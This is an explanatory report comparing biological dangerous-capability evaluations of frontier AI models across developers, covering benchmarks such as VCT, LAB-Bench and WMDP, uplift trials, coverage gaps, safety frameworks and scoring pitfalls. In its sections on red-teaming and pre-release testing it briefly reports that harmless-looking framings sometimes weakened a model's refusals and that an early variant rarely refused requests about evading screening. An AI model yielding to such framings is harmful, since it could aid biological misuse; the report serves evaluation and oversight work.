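# Comparing dangerous-capability evaluations across AI developers

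## What these tests measure and what a fair comparison requires

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers of large language models run these tests before release and report the results in a system card, which some call a model card or model report. Government institutes and non-profit organisations also run tests. The results can affect how a model is protected, because several developers have announced capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they will apply stronger protections. Anthropic applied such protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it decided it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use biological or similar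 weapons.

Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds and how much detail to publish. Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' biology evaluations in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that a reader could rarely tell how one developer's model would do on another's tests, except on a few public benchmarks that had become too easy. A higher score or a more alarming label in one system card therefore does not show that the model is more dangerous.

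### Kinds of evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides biology evaluations by method into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies with people. It counts agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools to work through a job, as benchmarks. But agentic tasks give different evidence from written questions, so they are better treated as a separate category.

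A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key or marking scheme, and is easy to repeat on each new model. By Ho and Berg's count, such benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A model that fails questions about virology laboratory work is unlikely to be of much help with it, but one that does well may still be of little use to a beginner. The person who wrote the question has already noticed that the experiment went wrong and described the failure in the right terms, which a beginner may not be able to do.

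Agentic tasks come closer to the actual work than written questions do. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) to test what models can do rather than what they know, according to its *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*. In one task, the model writes code for a laboratory robot that handles liquids. The tasks run entirely on a computer, though, and the test sets are small. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's model Beam with 12 other open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify). It includes two ABC-Bench tasks with ten DNA sequences each, and Beam came eleventh of the 13 on both. Yet Beam came first, by only a fraction of a point, on 100 written questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Models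 may therefore rank differently on different kinds of evaluation.

In expert red-teaming, specialists talk with the model freely and look for problems a fixed test would miss. When SecureBio examined two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three of its PhD scientists spent about 22 hours on red-teaming. They found that the model usually withheld practical detail, but that a harmless-looking framing could sometimes weaken its refusals and its "safer" answers occasionally still contained information open to misuse. Developers can use such findings to decide where to look, but the findings are hard to turn into a ranking because they depend on who asked and for how long. The three scientists also had trouble comparing GPT-5.5 with its predecessor because the two models had different guardrails.

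An uplift trial compares people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it with a stated baseline, such as the internet alone. The difference in their results is the uplift. This is the only method that directly measures what a model adds to a person's ability. However, trials are slow and expensive, and most have ended in a written plan rather than laboratory work. Their results also become outdated quickly. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, four new models with better biological capabilities appeared in the six months that the non-profit Active Site needed to publish one laboratory trial.

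### Three public benchmarks that recur in system cards

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the most demanding of the three. Its original version has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory and asks for a diagnosis or a next step. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts then reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. In the usual format, the model must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and almost never with ten.

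That format helps to explain the low human score. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, although they had internet access and answered only questions from areas where they had declared themselves competent. The first model to beat the median expert came out in February 2024. By April 2026 a pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, above every expert who had taken the test, and SecureBio had seen only one other developer's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, do the same. Strong models do not yet cluster near the top of VCT, so it is not saturated in the ordinary sense, but it has little use left as a comparison with people. It is also unclear whether 100% is the right ceiling, because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio noticed some questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. SecureBio also stresses that the techniques in the test are standard ones in daily beneficial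 use, and that it left out a small portion of material that it judged too hazardous.

LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024, was designed to test whether a model would make a useful assistant in biological research, but developers use four of its parts in their risk reports. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find an error planted in a laboratory protocol. SeqQA has exercises on DNA and other biological sequences, CloningScenarios has multi-step problems in copying and joining genes, and FigQA has questions about scientific figures. All four were originally multiple-choice. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble real ones and add that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

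By June 2025 they judged LAB-Bench largely saturated. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) agree that models are near the ceiling on some parts. They report that models have passed the human level on CloningScenarios, though they warn that the human comparison there has known weaknesses. The saturation is partly due to the format. OpenAI converted ProtocolQA to written answers and uses an expert baseline of 54% for that version. When Laurent and colleagues rebuilt the whole benchmark with open answers, longer protocols and material that the model must find for itself, current models' accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points.

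The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry, and the rest on cybersecurity. A group led from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI wrote it partly as a tool for research on removing dangerous knowledge from models (Li, Pan et al., 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Because publishing a list of truly dangerous facts would be dangerous, the questions cover knowledge that is closely related to those facts or leads up to them. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

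Most current models score high on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports a score of 84%, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The expert baseline came from a later RAND study, and Ho and Berg list WMDP-Bio among the benchmarks on which models had passed that baseline by mid-2025. A score of 85% is now very little evidence of whether a new model is more dangerous than its rivals.

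A benchmark with an average score near the ceiling can still contain a few questions that separate strong models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked at individual tasks across biology benchmarks and found that many were no longer informative, but a group of difficult ones still was. Recent gains were concentrated on these difficult tasks, which the researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. Dropping every old benchmark would lose that information, though a reader who has only the overall score cannot see it.

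### Capability, uplift, hazard and marginal risk

In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe SecureBio's work as moving from asking whether a model knows biology to the very different question of whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, which is its capability on this test. Novices with a search engine answer 10, and novices who also have the model answer 30, so the uplift is 20 questions. This is much less than the model's own 50-question lead over the novices because people ask it the wrong thing, distrust right answers, or accept wrong ones. Now suppose the developer offers the model only through a website, where a filter blocks nearly all such questions. The capability is the same, but the hazard, meaning the harm the model could add to the world given its safeguards and who can obtain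 it, stays small as long as the filter holds. If the developer published the parameters, anyone could run the model without the filter, and the hazard would grow. Finally, suppose a free rival model already brings novices to 28. The new model's marginal risk, meaning what it adds beyond the models and tools already available, then corresponds to two questions, even though the uplift over a search engine is still 20.

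Real figures for VCT follow the same pattern. The Hindustan Times reports scores of 22% for experts, 28% for novices working with models, and 55 to 61% for recent models alone. (SecureBio's 52.0% for GPT-5.5 is below that range, so the figures may come from different portions or formats of the test.) On this written test, novices with a model scored slightly higher than the experts but only about half as high as the models alone. In Active Site's laboratory trial with 153 novices, the models gave no significant uplift.

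Marginal risk is the most important measure for a release decision, and the easiest to make look small. Reflection AI rates Beam against comparable open-weight models, and the comparison group in its human trial had a rival model, Kimi K3, instead of the internet access that an ordinary uplift trial would have provided. That design is sensible for testing whether Beam adds to existing risk. But if every developer compares its model only with those already released, each release can count as harmless while the models' dangerous capabilities keep increasing. Developers should report the baseline with any marginal-risk figure, and preferably an uplift figure against the internet as well.

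### When two results are comparable

Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same questions, marked in the same way. Beam and GPT-5.5 both scored 52% on VCT, but Beam answered 107 text-only questions from a revised version and GPT-5.5 answered the full original set with images, so their equal scores don't show equal ability. For WMDP's chemistry part, Reflection AI recorded which of the four answer letters each model gave the highest probability, without letting it reason first. The best of its 13 models reached 78.2%, barely above the 76.5% that the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives for the older Llama 4 Maverick. Because marking affects scores, these numbers don't show how much chemistry the newer models have gained. Scores also depend on how refusals are marked. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that refuses often can score poorly even if it has the knowledge.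 If the evaluator leaves them out, the models are no longer scored on the same questions.

A fair comparison also requires testing the models with the same safeguards in place. OpenAI switched off its biological content filter for SecureBio's examination of GPT-5.5, but the refusal figures for GPT-5.4 were measured with its filters on, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about which model refuses more reliably in public use. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure capability, and testing the product as sold is the right way to measure hazard, but results from the two kinds of test can't be meaningfully compared.

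Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and settings that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. Laurent and colleagues found that web search and the ability to run code raised scores on sequence problems and removed much of the difference between models. An evaluator who gave these tools to only one model would have created an artificial gap. For this reason, SecureBio runs all the models on its public dashboard through one pipeline with identical settings. A prompt that suits one model may still hamper another, but identical settings allow a far better comparison than unknown ones.

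Finally, each result needs a stated uncertainty. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, and the questions are a sample of all those that the test-makers might have written, the 95% interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For Beam's 52% on 107 questions, the formula gives a margin of about 9.5 percentage points either way. The top model in that comparison, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, a lead too small to show on its own that it is better, although a question-by-question comparison would be more precise. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives intervals of about this kind for WMDP-Bio. The 86.4% and 86.3% are a tie, while the report's own model, CWM, is clearly lower at 78.1% ± 2.3. Readers need to check what a published margin covers. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3, whereas the formula gives a margin of more than 5 points for 322 questions.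 A margin as small as SecureBio's can only describe how much the score changes when the same questions are run again.

Risk labels from two developers are comparable only if the thresholds behind them mean the same thing. Reflection AI's "Limited" means no material change relative to comparable open-weight models, whereas Anthropic's threshold for Claude Opus 4 concerned the help a person with basic training could get. The same model could therefore qualify as "Limited" under Reflection's definition and still exceed Anthropic's threshold.

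Someone who has to say which of several models is more hazardous can take these matters in order:

1. List the evaluations that developers and outside evaluators have published for each model.
2. Check that the scores come from the same test, with the same marking.
3. Find out which version of each model the evaluators tested, and how hard they pushed it.
4. Read the wording of the thresholds before comparing any labels.
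5. Look for a common test, one that a single evaluator ran on all the models by one procedure.
6. Where there is none, estimate biological capability from general capability, the model's performance across many ordinary benchmarks, and widen the uncertainty.
7. Move from capability to hazard by taking in the safeguards, who can obtain the model, and the physical obstacles to making a weapon.
8. State the verdict together with its uncertainty.

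## Finding out what has been tested, and why some models are tested more

Before comparing scores, a reader has to find out which scores exist. A coverage table is a convenient way to record this. It has one row per model and one column for each kind of evaluation, here question benchmarks, agentic tasks, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. Each cell holds one of four marks:

- *Not reported*: the developer's documents mention no such test.
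- *Without numbers*: the developer says that it ran the test but publishes no figures.
- *Numbers*: the developer publishes figures.
- *Independent*: someone other than the developer ran the test.

A fifth mark, *not checked*, is for cells where nobody has looked for the documents yet. Without it, a reader could mistake an unfinished search for a missing test.

Each row should represent one model, not a company or product line. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Capability results for one are therefore evidence about the other, but refusal results are not, because GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of a set of questions on biological risk and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. Each cell also needs a date, since developers correct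 their documents. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on one SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2% because web search had been on in the original run but not in the comparison models' runs.

### Epoch AI's audit of June 2025

Ho and Berg looked for biological evaluations in the model cards of eight developers. They credited a release with evaluations only if the developer gave at least a line or two about methods and results. Claude Opus 4 had ten, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which share a system card, had four. Three of Anthropic's ten were uplift trials or red-team exercises, whereas all of OpenAI's were sets of questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had five, mostly multiple-choice. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but gave no detail except that the work included red-teaming. They found no published evaluations from xAI,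 Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, although a draft of xAI's risk policy said the company had "examined utilizing" four biological evaluations.

The audit notes that o4-mini was roughly level with Claude Opus 4 in general ability, but nobody knew how o4-mini would do on Anthropic's uplift trial, in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. OpenAI could not have repeated the trial exactly, because Anthropic had not published the marking scheme.

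Even Anthropic's own result was hard to interpret, so a cell marked "numbers" does not guarantee that readers can tell what the numbers mean. The card set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the score that people reached with the internet alone. That score was 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%. The card did not state the range of possible scores, so readers can't tell whether the scale ran past 100% or no model could ever have reached the threshold.

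Outside evaluators filled few of the gaps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five models in May 2024, and the think tank RAND covered more than 30 over several studies. But some of these results were published without the models' names, so they can't go in any row.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found the same inequality in July 2025 when it counted pages on frontier risks of all kinds. There were 36 in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 16 in the card for o3 and o4-mini, eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one for Llama 4. The institute found no safety evaluations for DeepSeek's R1 or xAI's Grok 3.

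### The table for 2026

Some of those gaps closed quickly. In its next edition, in winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed four benchmarks for xAI's Grok 4, including WMDP and a text-only VCT. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered nine developers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of the table below comes from that index's indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations, which summarises what each developer's documents contain. The independent results come from SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

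The last column lists newer models. A table like this goes out of date quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records eight releases by four developers between 9 and 18 November.

| Developer and model, spring 2026 | Question benchmarks | Agentic tasks | Expert red-teaming | Uplift trial | Newer model, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Independent | Numbers | Independent | Not reported | GPT-6.2 Astra: independent |
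| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Numbers | Numbers | Numbers | Not reported | Claude Opus 5.5: system card; Claude Fable 5.2: not checked |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Independent | Not reported | Without numbers | Not reported | Gemini 4 Carbon: not checked |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Numbers | Numbers | Not reported | Not reported | Muse Wonder: not checked |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Numbers | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Grok 4.7: not checked |
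| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | GLM-5.3-Flash: not checked |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Qwen4-Max: not checked |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | V4.1 Flash: not checked |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not checked |
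| Moonshot | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Kimi K3.1 Pro: not checked |
| Xiaomi | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Filling in some cells required judgement. Google describes red-team scenarios that experts designed for each stage of an attack, but the index lists quantitative comparisons only for the company's cyber tests, not its biology tests. Z.ai says it released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but it doesn't say what those evaluations were, so its statement doesn't count towards any biology cell. The index leaves out Moonshot and Xiaomi. The institute assumes company documents are truthful because it cannot verify them.

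Competitors sometimes publish test results that a model's developer has not. Reflection AI's report on Beam includes a VCT score for GLM-5.2, a later Z.ai model. Reflection ran the test independently of Z.ai but had an interest in how its own model compared, so the table cell for that score should include the tester's name.

The uplift column is empty for all nine models in the index. Anthropic ran two controlled trials with Claude Opus 4.6 but none with Opus 4.7. The index records no mention of a randomised trial from OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card. The nearest evidence for Google is a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories that used several models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Direct evidence on what the nine models add to a person's ability therefore comes from earlier models, even at the developers that test the most.

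Among the newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra has the fullest published record. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) places the card's biology section on pages 7 to 22. One new test, Bio-Probe, uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. In another new test, from Sequitur Research, the model plans and carries out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological evaluations, four on knowledge and troubleshooting and four on predicting how proteins, viruses and other biological systems behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons but not with novel ones, and reports results only modestly different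 from those of Claude Mythos 5.1.

A developer with a full row may still have tested poorly. The institute's expert panel graded the nine developers on risk assessment as a whole. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received the highest grade, a C+. Meta received a D+, xAI a D−, and the four developers with empty rows an F.

### Why some models are tested more

The table almost perfectly fits the explanation that developers test more when they have a published safety framework, a policy that names capability thresholds and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches them. All five developers with biology results have one. The index found no such framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek and urges Mistral to publish a full one. A developer with a framework has to check at each release whether the model has reached a threshold, and checking takes more work as models get closer to one. Anthropic's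 card for Claude 3 had a few paragraphs on two or three biological evaluations. Fifteen months later, when the company could no longer rule out that its newest model had reached the threshold, that model's card had more than ten pages on them.

But a framework does not determine how much testing follows. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Many frameworks commit the company only to steps that it "may consider" or will take "as appropriate". xAI had a draft framework in mid-2025 but no published biology results, and its card for Grok 4.1 gives results but assigns no risk tier. It is also uncertain whether having a framework leads a company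 to test more. A company that worries about biological weapons will probably both write a framework and run tests, and nine rows are too few to separate the effect of the framework from the effect of the worry.

Four sets of legal rules now bear on the question:

| Law | Date | Main duty on testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | State-of-the-art evaluations of systemic risks, and outside evaluators with some exceptions |
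| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A published framework, and a summary of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' part at each release |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | A similar summary at each release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | A similar summary, and a yearly outside audit |

These rules cannot have caused the earliest testing, because Anthropic and OpenAI published biology results before any of the rules applied. xAI's first results, for Grok 4, date from August 2025, the month the European duties began, so the rules could have influenced xAI. Legal influence seems more likely at Meta, which went from a bare statement about Llama 4 to about 19 pages on chemical and biological risk for Muse Spark, its first model in the table to appear after SB 53 took effect. But Meta had also changed its leadership by then,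 and the index's reviewers connect that change with a more serious attitude to risk, so the law is only one possible cause.

The provisions of the three state laws that the index sets out require a developer to summarise the assessments it made under its own framework. They don't prescribe a biology test, and a company whose framework calls for few assessments has little to summarise. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The Illinois audit will check whether the developer met its framework obligations, and a redacted version of the auditor's report will become public. Such an audit would be new, since the index found no independent review of safety evaluations at any of the nine companies.

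The European rules are more specific about testing, but much of the resulting information goes to the regulator rather than the public. Signatories of the Code supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office. A European developer could in principle test a model thoroughly, satisfy the regulator and publish no results. The public can't tell whether Mistral has done this.

Three of the four empty rows belong to Chinese developers, and for them the legal explanation is stronger. According to the index, no binding national rule or standard in China addresses frontier risks or defines how a company should assess them. A draft Shanghai standard lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the capabilities of concern, but its evaluation requirements cover only cyberattacks. A national policy document calls for attention to knowledge of biological weapons but has no legal force. Chinese companies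 must also make filings and undergo security assessments, so they may have less reason than American companies to publish voluntary reports. An empty row is therefore weaker evidence of indifference for a Chinese company than it would be for a company in California.

Cost is a good explanation for the empty uplift column. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that a jump in cyber capability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Steph Guerra of RAND adds in the same article that nobody can test biology from end to end, because nobody can let a participant build a weapon. Red-teaming and human baselines are also expensive. Anthropic used nine biology experts and two chemistry experts for Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had 19 people with doctorates set the baseline for one set of questions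 and 12 for another.

But cost can't explain an empty cell under question benchmarks. WMDP is public, a program can mark it, and human baselines already exist. Z.ai ran GLM-5 on CyberGym, a demanding benchmark on finding flaws in real software, and reported a score of 43.2%, so it can also run a multiple-choice biology test.

The CyberGym result suggests a commercial incentive instead. Z.ai presented the score as a sign of ability, and the index notes that it was unrelated to risk assessment. A good score on finding software flaws attracts customers, while a good score on troubleshooting virology work mostly attracts questions about safeguards. Ho and Berg argue that developers have a reason to under-report or under-test biological capabilities, because alarming results lead to safety measures that slow developers down. But every developer has this reason, so it can explain unequal testing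 only if something offsets it at some companies, such as a framework, a law or a reputation for caution.

The incentive may be strongest for open-weight models. Users can remove any filter from such a model, so an alarming result leaves its developer with few options besides delaying the release or changing the model. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, all known for open-weight releases, fit this pattern. Reflection AI is an exception, having published question benchmarks, agentic tasks and a human trial for its open-weight model Beam.

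Developers can legitimately withhold some details to keep hazardous information secret. For example, a marking scheme for a weapons-planning task could help an attacker. This risk can justify a cell marked "without numbers" but hardly ever one marked "not reported", because a developer reveals nothing dangerous by saying that it ran a test. Ho and Berg also found omissions with no obvious connection to danger, such as the range of possible scores, the elicitation methods and whether the red-teamers were experts. STREAM, a reporting standard for such evaluations, calls for details of this kind.

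The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but independent biology results still mostly cover models whose developers already test a good deal. With a closed model, an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test before release or without safeguards. OpenAI and Google both told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave was between two and three weeks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar schedule, with access on 26 October, a final report on 13 November and the public release four days later. In that time, SecureBio found that an early variant rarely refused requests about evading screening when its outer filters were off, and OpenAI then corrected the problem.

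Developers also influence what the public learns. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release test results, and some findings from government institutes remain internal. A model may therefore have been tested independently even if its "independent" cell is empty. Evaluators also have no power over whether a model is released. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that companies allow outside testing but don't have to act on the results.

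Evaluators need no permission to test open-weight models. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work autonomously, published a report on DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists that report as having "no company involvement" and the reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. The DeepSeek and Qwen tests covered autonomy, not biology, but an evaluator could fill the empty biology cells in the same way. The obstacle is a lack of money and of anyone whose job is to test these models.

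### Why the number of tests does not measure hazard

The model with the most tests isn't necessarily the most dangerous or the safest. Developers run more tests when a model approaches a threshold, but also when they are more cautious or better funded, and readers can't tell from the count alone which of these reasons applies.

The number of tests also depends on how they are counted. Ho and Berg counted ten for Claude Opus 4 by treating four parts of LAB-Bench as one test. Had they counted the parts separately, the total would have been 13. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they counted four tests that a program could mark, whereas *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a critical review of developers' safety reporting, counts six multiple-choice tests.

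That review's more serious complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro is that Google concluded the model lacked dangerous capabilities without saying which results would have changed that conclusion. A test supports a safety claim only if some possible result would have counted against the claim, so five tests without a stated threshold may be worth less than one with a threshold. In June 2025 Ho and Berg found no clear thresholds for individual tests at OpenAI, Google or Meta. OpenAI has since given an indicative threshold of 80% for high capability on the biological-risk questions, and GPT-Rosalind-6 reached 85.0% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

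Silence requires similar care. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is hazardous, and its developer then publishes nothing. How much this should change the estimate depends on when the developer would have kept quiet:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence if hazardous) / P(silence if not hazardous).

If the company never publishes biology results, silence is equally likely whether or not the model is hazardous, and the estimate stays at 20%. If it instead publishes 90% of reassuring results but only half of alarming ones, silence is five times as likely for a hazardous model (0.5 / 0.1). The odds then rise from 0.25 to 1.25, and the chance of hazard becomes about 56%. These numbers are invented, but they show why silence from DeepSeek, which had also published no biology results for R1, is almost uninformative, while a missing biology section in Anthropic's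 or OpenAI's next system card would be a warning. Silence doesn't lower the estimate in either case, and could do so only if developers kept quiet mainly about models that were obviously too weak to matter.

### Models far below the frontier

Some developers can reasonably claim that their models need less testing because a much stronger model has been tested extensively and found not to be hazardous. The EU Code accepts a version of this argument, since a signatory need not engage outside evaluators for a model already shown to be as safe as another. The gaps in general capability can be large. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon 59 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average over nine evaluations, against 50 for Meta's Muse Wonder and 32 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 65, according to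 PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

The argument holds only if the stronger model's capability was low enough to be harmless. If the stronger model is safe because of its filters, a weaker open-weight model without filters could be more hazardous. The weaker model also has to be compared with a fixed capability level rather than the current leading model, because the frontier keeps advancing. A model that only matches Claude Opus 4 today is far behind the frontier, but it is still at the level where Anthropic thought stronger protections were necessary.

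The exemption also ends whenever the developer releases a better model. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the Future of Life Institute chose its companies in April 2026, and it released V4 afterward. The argument doesn't cover a model with extra training in biology either, because its general score may understate its ability in that field.

Even where the argument holds, it justifies running fewer tests, not skipping them all. Written questions are most informative about weak models, and running one public benchmark, such as WMDP, costs little. A low score would be much better evidence that a model needs no further testing than its position in a general ranking.

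## Checking whether two scores come from the same test

Two results in the same column of a coverage table can come from different tests. Developers often alter a public benchmark but keep its name, and the alteration can hide a model's improvement over its predecessor. This happened with OpenAI's o1 and o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test.

### The o1 and o3 scores

OpenAI's system card for o3 gives both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on VCT, which suggests that o3 was no better at troubleshooting virology work. When SecureBio later tested them, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, trace the difference to the answer format. OpenAI asked for the single correct option in each question. SecureBio used its usual multiple-response format, which asks for every correct statement. It publicly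 recommended that format only after the o3 card came out.

The stricter format can separate models by magnifying small differences in accuracy. If each question has six statements, and a model judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole question right is *q*⁶. With *q* = 0.84 it scores 35%, and with *q* = 0.872 it scores 44%, so a gain of about three points per statement becomes a gain of nine points in the score. Real judgements aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it also shows that a nine-point difference in one format isn't equivalent to a nine-point difference in the other.

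Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% could be the saturation point of the easier format. That is possible, but a ceiling that low would mean that neither model could get the other 41% of questions right, either because they were too hard or because the answer key was wrong. There are other explanations. The o3 card used an early version of VCT with slightly different questions, and chance alone can hide a gap of several points. Whatever the explanation, 59% can be compared only with other single-answer scores, and 44% only with other multiple-response scores.

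### What to check

A changed test often has a different number of questions. The original VCT has 322, but OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 describes 350 virology questions from SecureBio. A developer may also run only part of a benchmark. On CVE-Bench, which asks models to break into web applications, OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems with the rest. A model that solved all 34 would score 100%, but it would score 85% on the full benchmark if it failed the other six. Two versions of a test can have the same number of questions but different content, so a release date helps too. Reflection AI gives a release date of 21 August 2025 for the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), a SecureBio test similar to the VCT but on routine laboratory methods.

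A text-only run of VCT leaves out about two-thirds of the test, including every question that requires reading a photograph of a failed experiment. SecureBio therefore plots scores on the text-only questions separately, and readers should not compare scores across the two series.

The answer format also determines the expected score from random guessing, which is 25% on single-answer questions with four options and 10% on those with ten. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) covers ten datasets with between two and ten options per question, so it compares accuracy with each question's chance level instead of a flat 25%. A common adjustment is (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), where *s* is the score and *g* the guessing rate. It turns 59% on four-option questions into 45%. The adjustment removes only the benefit of guessing. It can't convert a single-answer score into a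 multiple-response one, because the two formats require different judgements.

Two evaluators can mark the same answers differently. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) scored multiple-response questions both by exact match and by edit distance, the number of selections that must be added or removed to reach the correct set. Someone who misses one statement out of eight fails by exact match but does quite well by edit distance. Even exact match depends on the software that reads the answer. Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, so the program treated clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign for every model before marking. An evaluator who used the same template without this correction would have understated what those models knew.

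A person or another model has to grade open-ended answers. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge, Reflection AI used a jury of three models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) that were also among the models it was comparing. The jury may have been biased, because a model may favour answers that resemble its own, and a different jury could give different scores.

A human baseline is useful only if the people took the same test as the model. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had no expert scores for VCT. Reed and colleagues added them, but warned that the experts had taken the harder multiple-response version while the model had taken the single-answer version. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 states that all its models exceed the median expert baseline of 22.1% on the 350 virology questions, which it labels only as multiple choice. That baseline comes from the multiple-response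 format. If OpenAI's version asked for a single answer out of four, random guessing would average 25%, which is higher than the expert baseline.

Baselines also represent different levels of expert performance. The same OpenAI card compares models with the median expert on virology, with a consensus of experts on ProtocolQA, and with the expert at the 80th percentile (36.4%) on TroubleshootingBench, which asks about errors in unpublished laboratory protocols. A model can therefore be "above expert level" on one test and below it on another without being any weaker on the second. The conditions under which experts take the test also matter. Zhang and colleagues used baselines in which experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except their own colleagues and language models. Many experts answer only part of a test. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert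 except, on one way of counting, a person who had answered two questions.

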